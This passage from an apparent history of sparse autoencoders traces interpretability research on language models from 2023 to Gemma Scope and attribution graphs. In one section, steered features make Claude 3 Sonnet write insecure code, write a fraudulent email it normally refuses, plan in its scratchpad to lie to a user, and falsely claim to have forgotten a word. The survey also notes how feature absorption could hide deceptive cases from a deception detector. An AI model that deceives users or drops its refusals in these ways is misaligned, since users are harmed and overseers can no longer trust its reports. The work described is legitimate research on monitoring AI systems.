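The SAE recovered the directions almost completely, which somewhat surprised the researchers. It worked with almost any penalty within a factor of ten and with dictionaries up to about eight times the true number of features. Olshausen and Field's method had passed a similar test with artificial images in 1996, though it ran a full search for each code. The researchers' surprise therefore suggests that the two communities had little contact, although Conjecture's researchers did cite the 1996 paper and a textbook proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations.

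Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for other signs that the penalty and the dictionary size were right. In the artificial data, dead features began to appear when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The losses also changed little near the best penalty, and two dictionaries matched most closely when the smaller one had the right size.

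They then trained SAEs on a six-layer transformer that had learned from Wikipedia, and all three signs looked different from how they had in the artificial data. No features died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. They tentatively suggested that a model with 256 dimensions represented more than 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension. Sharkey later regretted giving this number because readers took it too seriously. He also suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

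Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again with a tiny language model and reported the results in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from January and February 2023. The model's residual stream, the state that passes from layer to layer, had 16 dimensions, and its MLP layers had 64 neurons. This time the plots resembled those from the artificial data much more closely.

### Scores from other language models

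Sharkey supervised the next group, which used public models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Dictionary sizes ranged from half to eight times the dimension of the data. Each SAE learned from between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, collected while the model processed text from the Pile, a public corpus, and training took less than an hour on one A40 graphics card.

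To compare many features without reading them all, Cunningham and colleagues adopted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons earlier that year:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages in which the feature is strongly active, together with its activation on every token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-3.5 receives only this description and predicts the activations in ten other passages, of which five are strongly active and five random.
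3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The predicting model never sees the true activations of the passages it is scored on, so it can't interpret a vague description generously to fit them. The scores are modest in absolute terms. The first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the highest score was for a feature for the number 5.

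The group's early results, posted in July 2023, depended heavily on the details of scoring. In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored no better than individual dimensions. The group found that some dimensions stay high throughout a passage, for instance in text full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" then separates active passages from random ones but does not identify which tokens matter. When the group scored active and random passages separately, the SAE features beat every baseline in both. This explanation is plausible, but the group found it after seeing a disappointing result.

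The September paper compares 150 features from each method. The SAE features again had the highest combined score, ahead of single dimensions, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis. Their advantage was large in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were only comparable to independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had little advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may depend on their effect on the output, which the scoring does not measure.

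They also tested whether the model uses the features. In one task, Pythia-410M had to complete a sentence about Alice giving Bob a snack. The researchers ran the model on a version with another name in place of Bob, recorded the code c̄, and then changed the activations for the original sentence:

x ← x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Changing a few chosen SAE features moved the model's predictions closer to those for the other name than changing the same number of PCA components did. This advantage disappeared without the sparsity penalty. In another test, removing a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

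Three of their results fit less well with the idea of recovering a model's true features. Replacing the activations of layer 2 in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40, so the SAE had lost information that the model uses. The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth, with no bend that would indicate a single correct decomposition. Features from dictionaries smaller than the layer were also about as easy to interpret as those from overcomplete ones, so good interpretability scores are not evidence of superposition.

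### One small transformer in great detail

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Before turning to dictionary learning, Bricken and colleagues had tried the other remedies proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* and had come to think that preventing superposition during training would not be enough.

For example, suppose the next token is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and gives the other three tokens equal probability, so the average loss is ¾·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

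Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on an SAE, partly because SAEs can learn from very large datasets. They also worried that an iterative search might be too strong and find features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition. By this argument, the weakness of a one-pass encoder is an advantage, but only if the encoder makes roughly the same errors as the model.

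The researchers chose a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. More data made the features look sharper. The researchers periodically reset dead features to match data points that the SAE reconstructed badly.

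For a few features they replaced personal judgement with a statistical test. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, 25 per cent of those on which it was barely active, and 98 per cent of those on which its activation was above 5. The feature also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", for which the dictionary contained another feature.

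Bricken and colleagues also changed the feature's activation. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. To test whether the feature could produce Arabic on its own, they set it to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and they report that the results fitted their interpretation. This evidence is stronger than the activating texts alone, because the SAE's training did not use the model's output.

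They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a similar feature in it, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original. No single neuron matched the feature, since the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages. The researchers admit that they picked this and similar features because they were easy to test. To let readers judge the rest, they put the features of 90 dictionaries online. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found no satisfactory one.

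### Codebook features

Later in October, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, published a method that changes the model. They insert a bottleneck into each layer, which replaces the activation vector a with the sum of the k most similar entries in a learned codebook:

a → Σᵢ∈S cᵢ

The set S contains the k codes with the largest cosine similarity to a. A code is either on or off, whereas an SAE feature varies in strength. Because the bottleneck disrupts the model, Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network. Performance was much worse when they left the model's own weights unchanged.

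For a test with known answers, they trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to any of ten others. The transformer had 128 dimensions and up to 20,000 codes per codebook. In the version they analysed, with 10,000 codes and k = 1, individual codes identified the machine's states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state made the model predict as if the machine were in that state.

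The transformer was easier to read with one active code per codebook, but it produced valid transitions only 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original. With k = 128 the figure rose to 95.8 per cent, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to read.

They also applied codebooks to a model with 21 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and to one with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They could steer the generated text towards a topic, such as dragons, by switching on codes for it. With k = 8 in the attention layers, the larger model predicted 46.7 per cent of tokens correctly, down from 50.5 per cent. An ordinary model less than half the size, with 160 million parameters, reached 46.8 per cent. An SAE avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, but it reconstructs the model's activations incompletely.

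### What had changed since the BERT study

| | Yun and colleagues (2021) | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Tamkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | Pythia-70M and 410M | One-layer transformer | Models with 21M and 410M parameters |
| Dictionary | One for all layers | One per layer | One for the MLP layer | Separate codebooks within each layer |
| Sparse code | FISTA search | One-pass encoder | One-pass encoder | k most similar codes |
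| Training vectors | 40 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion | Fine-tuning on text |
| Evaluation | Mostly by hand | Automated scores | Statistical tests and inspection | Precision against neurons |
| Interventions on features | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-pass encoder mattered mainly for speed. Yun and colleagues needed two days on a gaming GPU to compute 40 million codes with FISTA. At that rate, a single pass over Anthropic's 8 billion vectors would have taken more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues used at most 50 million vectors, not many more than Yun and colleagues, so for them the encoder was a convenience. Image researchers had already replaced iterative search with a one-pass encoder by 2010.

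The 2021 design arguably handled multiple layers better, because they shared one dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues had to reconstruct the links between layers afterwards by removing features in one layer and recording which features weakened in the next. They used this method to trace a feature that predicts closing brackets.

Automated scores made it possible to compare SAEs with other methods on hundreds of features. Scoring that many by hand is tiring and prone to wishful thinking, but automated scores are limited by the models that produce them. The interventions are the more important change because they showed that the model's output depends on the learned directions. Goh had already intervened on his face model, so the technique was new only for dictionaries learned from language models.

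Yun and colleagues also had a theory, based on word vectors and skip connections. *Toy Models of Superposition* added an explanation of why a network would use more directions than it has dimensions, and predicted that sparser features would overlap more. This account gave researchers a reason to train overcomplete dictionaries and to keep going when early results were poor, though the 2023 experiments did not confirm it.

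### People, money and places of publication

Anthropic employees wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* with Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, and *Towards Monosemanticity* lists 24 Anthropic employees as authors. Anthropic published both on its own website, not in a journal or at a conference. Conjecture posted its interim report on a forum for AI safety research. The company's researchers wrote there that they were sharing early results so that others could build on them, and they asked whether the project still served their safety goals. They did not release their code, but in June 2023 researchers outside the company published a replication that anyone could use.

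The group around Cunningham was much more loosely organised. The authors gave their affiliations as EleutherAI, which began as an online collective of volunteers, the MATS mentoring programme, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Sharkey had joined. In July 2023 they invited readers to work with them through EleutherAI's chat server. Money came from several sources:

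- The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, supported Logan Riggs.
- Open Philanthropy, a foundation, supported Robert Huben.
- AI Safety Support funded the MATS programme, which Cunningham attended.
- The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the computing power, and OpenAI gave credits for the scoring.

Most of this funding would not have existed without the safety motive. A university group could afford the computing, so the grants mainly paid for people's time. Academic venues accepted the work soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS conference workshop in 2023, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published it at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

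*Codebook Features* came partly from academia and partly from a safety-motivated group. Alex Tamkin did the work at Stanford University before moving to Anthropic, Noah Goodman is a Stanford academic, and Mohammad Taufeeque worked at FAR AI, a non-profit concerned with AI safety.

### Whether the 2023 papers were independent

The authors' accounts suggest that the papers had a common origin, although their appearance within about six weeks of each other looks like what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently by several researchers. All three 2023 papers cite *Toy Models of Superposition* for the problem they address. Bricken and colleagues write that the earlier reports on SAEs "independently investigated" the approach in response to that paper, and they describe their own SAE as similar to Sharkey's. Sharkey, reviewing Conjecture's report later, calls the Cunningham and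 Bricken papers parallel works that used its method or a slight modification of it.

Researchers also exchanged drafts and results. Trenton Bricken commented on Conjecture's report before its publication, and by June 2023 he had replicated its toy experiments at Anthropic. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on an earlier version of Cunningham's paper. Tamkin commented on *Toy Models of Superposition* and later co-authored *Towards Monosemanticity*.

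The groups ran separate experiments on different models and trained their own SAEs, so it is meaningful that both found readable features with the expected effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues cite the results on multilayer models as support for their own, since a one-layer model might have been a special case. *Codebook Features* also differs more in method, because it builds on vector quantisation, an older technique for compressing signals.

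The groups did not all arrive at the idea of using an SAE independently. Anthropic might still have reached it without Conjecture, since its own 2022 paper had named sparse coding as a remedy and Bricken had published on sparse features in denoising autoencoders that year. Sharkey estimates that the interim report brought the research programme forward by "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months". This is one participant's guess about one safety group's lead over another. The lead over academic researchers who had never read *Toy Models of Superposition* could be much longer.

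## Scale, engineering and public tools, 2024 onward

By the end of 2023, SAEs had produced readable features in a one-layer transformer and in models with up to 410 million parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI first showed that SAEs could work on commercial language models in May and June 2024, with dictionaries of millions of features for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Weaknesses that had been tolerable in small dictionaries became serious at this size, and much of the later work tried to fix them. Researchers also began to use dictionaries to trace how a model computes its output, and several groups publicly released trained dictionaries.

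### Up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Anthropic published the results on its website in May 2024 and posted them to a preprint server only two years later. Like the SAEs of 2023, these had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, so the main change was their size.

A failed run at this size is expensive, so the researchers first did many small runs. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination of features and steps with the lowest loss. This loss fell roughly as a power law of the budget, which let them extrapolate to the largest run. OpenAI researchers had introduced the procedure for language models in 2020. But the procedure optimises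 the training loss, which Templeton and colleagues call only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

Many features never became useful. About 2 per cent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working features.

Even these dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N working features probably contains a concept that occurs more than once in N tokens of text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features, some 80 times as many as the largest one had. If the training data must grow in the same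 proportion, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the computing needed rises with the square of the number of features, by a factor of roughly 7,000. They expected that finding all the features with existing methods would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

The features they did find were often abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Most features did not simply duplicate a neuron. In a random sample, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

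To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers fixed its strength at a chosen value c while the model was running:

x ← x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. A feature that responds to errors in computer code is more informative. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its strength, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error.

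Other features concerned the risks that had motivated the research. When the researchers set a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. Strengthening a feature for fraudulent emails made the model write one, which it normally refuses to do. With a feature for secrecy strengthened, it wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. When they strengthened a feature for honesty or one for inner conflict, it replied that it still had the word.

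Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these results. A model trained on millions of stories will represent deception whether or not it deceives anyone. When they asked Claude about itself, features for dangerous AI were among the most active, but the model might use these to explain that it is harmless. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and that the more interesting question is when such features become active. The sparse autoencoders' training data also contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude.

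### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Two weeks after Anthropic, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on activations from about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, over 40 billion tokens. Co-author Gabriel Goh had applied sparse coding to the internal representations of neural networks in 2016.

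Gao and his co-authors dropped the L1 penalty and used the top-k rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders. Their main contribution was a recipe for keeping features alive. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the features died in their tests. They made two changes:

- At the start of training, each feature's encoder weights point in the same direction as its dictionary vector. The two can drift apart later.
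- Features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens get a second task. The SAE uses the most promising of them, typically 512, to reconstruct the error e = x − x̂ that the active features have left. Training adds a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, where ê is this reconstruction of the error.

The second task gives dead features a gradient that points them towards whatever the dictionary does not yet reconstruct. It added only about 10 per cent to the computation. In OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE, 7 per cent of the features were dead. Makhzani and Frey had dealt with the same problem differently in 2013, by starting with a large k and lowering it.

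The remaining problems were in engineering. The largest SAE did not fit on one graphics processor, so the researchers split it into 512 parts. They also wrote routines that skip the zeros in the sparse code, which in theory can cut the number of operations by up to a factor of six. Even so, they lacked the computing power to keep training this SAE until its error stopped falling.

Gao and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure of what an SAE loses. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and estimated how much computing it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. It would take 10 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-4. Earlier studies had compared the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance by that measure, but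 zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

They also pointed out that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is not enough. A dictionary with a separate element for every possible data point would reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active element at a time, yet explain nothing.

Studying how SAEs scale did not require a commercial model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes top-k SAEs trained on vectors that represent the abstracts of scientific papers. For astronomy papers with 16 active features, the normalised reconstruction error followed

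L(n) = 0.61·n^(−0.12)

where n is the number of features. Doubling the dictionary therefore reduces the error by about 8 per cent. What needed GPT-4 was the finding that the pattern holds for GPT-4.

### Shrinkage and thresholds

In 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey pointed out that the L1 penalty shrinks feature activations in SAEs and proposed correcting the activations after training.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed it during training. An encoder has to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are, and only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, therefore gave the encoder two outputs:

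z = [W_gate x + b_gate > 0] · ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

The bracket equals 1 for features that pass the gate and 0 for all others. The penalty applies only to the values inside the gate. The rows of W_mag are rescaled copies of the rows of W_gate, which keeps the encoder small.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared gated and ordinary SAEs on open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The ordinary SAEs were given 50 per cent more features because gated ones take more compute to train. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features for the same reconstruction accuracy. Correcting an ordinary SAE's feature strengths after training closed only a small part of the gap, so the gate must also have led to better dictionary directions.

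People may find features from gated SAEs easier to interpret, but the evidence is unclear. Raters judged 342 features from two models without knowing which type of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

The same laboratory soon simplified the design. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the encoder's ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own threshold.

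A JumpReLU can remove interference without shrinking a feature's true values. Suppose a feature occurs at strength 0.5 or 1, and interference from other features produces a value of 0.3 when the feature is absent. With a ReLU, the encoder can remove the false signal by subtracting 0.3, but this reduces the true values to 0.2 and 0.7, and rescaling can restore only one of them. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 gives the correct values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

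The function also follows from older mathematics. Under an L1 penalty, one step of iterative thresholding is a ReLU with a bias, as derived in the section on machine learning. If the penalty is instead λ for each active element, each entry of the code minimises

½(u − v)² + ηλ·[u ≠ 0]

where v is the value after a gradient step of size η, and the bracket is 1 if u is not zero. Keeping u = v costs ηλ, and setting u = 0 costs v²/2. For non-negative codes, the best choice is to keep v unchanged if it exceeds √(2ηλ) and to discard it otherwise, which is a JumpReLU. Signal-processing researchers call this hard thresholding and used it on wavelets in the 1990s. An autoencoder from 2014 already had such a threshold, and the name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending image classifiers against manipulated inputs.

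The new part was a way to learn the thresholds. A tiny change in θ usually has no effect on the loss for a single input, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change, because a few values always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this average:

(E[2θ d·(x − x̂) | a = θ] − λ)·p(θ)

Here a is the encoder's value before the threshold, d is the feature's direction, and p(θ) is the density of values at the threshold. The expectation measures how much worse the reconstruction gets if the SAE drops a borderline activation, and λ is how much dropping it reduces the penalty. If λ is larger, training raises the threshold. The researchers estimated the slope from inputs with a in a narrow window around θ, using a 2013 technique for discontinuous functions.

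On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated ones and at least as well as top-k ones. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06 per cent) were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret.

Glen Taggart proposed a very similar activation function at about the same time as the gated SAE, and several groups tried to fix shrinkage within a few months. By 2024, enough people were training SAEs that someone else would probably have found any particular fix soon. Earlier sparse coding also helped directly, since "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" credits conversations about K-SVD with inspiring part of the work.

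### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

The features in a dictionary depend on its size, and a better activation function does not determine which ones it should contain. In an example of feature splitting, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each for a narrower aspect of the city. Olshausen had already reported in 2013 that new kinds of element appear in image dictionaries as they grow.

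Splitting becomes a serious problem when a general feature develops exceptions. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter. One feature seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A more specific feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. They called this feature absorption and found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

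Absorption happens because it lowers the L1 penalty. Let d₁ and d₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, where d₁ represents "begins with S" and d₂ represents everything else about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then x = d₁ + d₂. An SAE can use both elements at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. It can also replace d₂ with a unit vector along d₁ + d₂ and use only that element at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct x perfectly, so training favours the second dictionary. This dictionary also needs one active element instead of two, so SAEs that limit the number of active elements, such as JumpReLU and top-k SAEs, can show absorption too.

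In safety work, absorption could cause a feature that seems to detect deception to fail to activate in cases for which the dictionary has a more specific feature. Inspecting the texts that activate the general feature would not reveal the missed cases.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, are one remedy. Noa Nabeshima and a group around Bart Bussmann published versions of the idea separately in December 2024. The first m features have to reconstruct the data without the rest, for several values of m:

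Σₘ ‖x − D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for d₁ but not for a feature specific to "short". The reconstruction error for "short" is 2 if d₁ is inactive and 1 if it is active, so d₁ has to activate on "short" as it does on other words starting with "s". Later features then only have to reconstruct d₂. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, nested dictionaries reduced absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Academic researchers had used the same principle to learn ordered representations in 2014 and to shorten embeddings in 2022, when they introduced the name Matryoshka.

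### From describing activations to tracing computation

An SAE shows which features are active in a layer, but not how the model computed them or what it does with them. Templeton and colleagues began to investigate this by giving the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To find the features that mattered for the answer, "Sacramento", they multiplied each feature's activation by the effect a small change in the feature would have on the output. The most influential features included those for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals.

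Activation strength alone would have been a poor guide to which features mattered. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active. Of the ten features whose removal changed the answer most, eight were among the ten with the highest estimated influence, but only three were among the ten most active. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. Because they examined a single layer, they also could not see how the model got from one feature to the next.

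Connecting features across layers is difficult because the MLP in each layer is nonlinear, so the influence of an earlier feature on a later one can change with every input. In June 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda proposed replacing the MLP with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − W_dec z‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

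If d_j is the dictionary vector of an earlier transcoder feature and e_i the encoder vector of a later one, the direct contribution of the first to the second, apart from the model's normalisation of activations, is

z_j·(d_j · e_i)

The factor in brackets does not depend on the input, so researchers can calculate it once from the weights to learn how strongly the two features are connected in general. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders about as interpretable as SAEs.

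In 2010, Jianchao Yang and colleagues used sparse coding to turn blurred image patches into sharp ones. They learned two dictionaries, one for blurred patches and one for sharp patches, with a shared code. They computed the code from a blurred patch, then combined it with the sharp-patch dictionary to produce a sharp version. A transcoder uses the same approach, with an MLP's input and output in place of the two patches, although its inventors may not have had this work in mind.

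In October 2024, Anthropic researchers described crosscoders, which are even closer to it. A crosscoder computes one code from the activations of several layers and reconstructs all of them:

z = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l x^l + b) and x̂^l = W_dec^l z

A feature that persists through ten layers appears once in a crosscoder but ten times in separate SAEs. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun pursued the same aim in 2021 with a single dictionary for all layers of BERT. Their dictionary required a feature to keep the same direction in every layer, while a crosscoder can give it a different direction in each.

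Researchers can also train a crosscoder on one layer of two models, such as a model before and after safety training, to find which features the training added. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that the L1 penalty can shrink a feature's direction in one of the models to zero, which makes a shared feature look new. They largely avoided this problem with a variant of the top-k rule.

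Anthropic combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder, which it applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 with up to 30 million features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design is resource-intensive because an 18-layer model needs 171 decoder matrices, one for each permitted pair of layers, compared with 18 for ordinary transcoders.

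The researchers then drew an attribution graph for each prompt:

1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and add the remaining error at each point, so that the output is the same as the original model's.
2. They hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values they had for this prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.
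3. They calculate these contributions, keep those that matter most for the output, and group similar features by hand.
4. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph links intermediate steps that the 2024 study could only list, and the intervention is good evidence that the model uses them.

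The transcoder version of the model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of cases when the error terms that correct its output were left out. The graphs do not explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because the researchers hold its attention patterns fixed. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

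Attempts to write down a network's internal procedure are much older than SAEs. Barez and colleagues compare the recent circuit studies with work from the 1990s that extracted finite state automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states, from recurrent neural networks. The estimates of influence also have precedents in methods for explaining image classifiers. But no known work in sparse coding had replaced a network's layers with learned dictionaries to trace its computation.

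### Public dictionaries and their cost

Outsiders could browse the features of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 but could not experiment with the models' activations, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights private. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry.

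Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million features, although many of these probably overlap. It covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Including versions at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Gemma Scope also includes transcoders for the smallest model. The licence lets anyone use and modify the SAEs.

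The project used more than 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. The researchers estimated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as generating them once more.

Training a single SAE takes far less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 features processes a batch in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's 2018-generation chips. With 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, excluding the time needed to generate the activations. A well-equipped university group could have trained a few such SAEs, but could hardly have trained them for every layer of several models at several sizes.

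Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, uses nested training and includes cross-layer transcoders. The company reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters for the release.

Universities also produced large sets of SAEs. In October 2024, Zhengfu He and colleagues, mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, released Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, at two dictionary sizes. Academics could therefore build a comprehensive set for a medium-sized model by late 2024. But Llama Scope uses the top-k recipe and builds on the safety groups' results, so it doesn't show that academics would have built such a set without the earlier SAE papers.

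Individuals and small organisations made the tools easier to use. Samuel Marks released dictionaries and training code in 2023, and Joseph Bloom published SAEs for all layers of GPT-2 small in early 2024. Bloom's code grew into SAELens, a widely used training library. In 2023, Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it and change its strength in a running model. Lieberum and colleagues hosted the Gemma Scope demonstration there.

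In May 2025, researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme released open code for generating attribution graphs, with an interface on Neuronpedia. The code works on small open models and can use the Gemma Scope transcoders. A student with a rented graphics card can now do the same kind of analysis on a small model that had required Anthropic's own model and computing power a few months earlier.

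### Ancestors and resources

The table sorts the main items from this period by their relation to earlier work. "Inherited" means the technique already existed in nearly the same form, and "adapted" means researchers changed it or used it for a new purpose. A resemblance to an older method does not show that the later researchers knew of it. The last column refers to the original work, because much of it now takes fewer resources to repeat.

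| Item | Relation to earlier work | Closest ancestor | Private weights or company-scale computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAEs | Inherited | k-sparse autoencoders, 2013 | Only for GPT-4 |
| Gated SAEs | Adapted | Separate selection and estimation in K-SVD (2006) and the relaxed lasso (2007) | No |
| JumpReLU SAEs | Activation inherited, training adapted | Hard thresholding, 1990s | No |
| Revival of dead features | Adapted | Gradual lowering of k, 2013 | Only for the largest SAEs |
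| Scaling laws for SAEs | Adapted | Scaling laws for language models, 2020 | Only for commercial models |
| Steering with features | Adapted | Goh's face model, 2016 | Only for Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Measurement of absorption | No known precedent | None | No, but it relied on released SAEs |
| Nested dictionaries | Adapted | Ordered representations, 2014 | No |
| Transcoders | Adapted | Paired image dictionaries, 2010 | No |
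| Crosscoders | Adapted | Paired image dictionaries, 2010, and the shared BERT dictionary, 2021 | Not in principle |
| Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs | No known precedent in sparse coding | Automata from recurrent networks, 1990s | Yes, for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Dictionaries for every layer of several models | No known precedent at this size | The shared BERT dictionary, 2021 | Yes, for Gemma Scope |

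University researchers with access to open models could have developed most of the new techniques, and students helped develop some of them, including Dunefsky at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia. Academics would have needed Anthropic's and OpenAI's cooperation to produce the results on Claude and GPT-4. Other researchers learned from those results that large dictionaries were worth building, before anyone outside a company had spent the money to find out.

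## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

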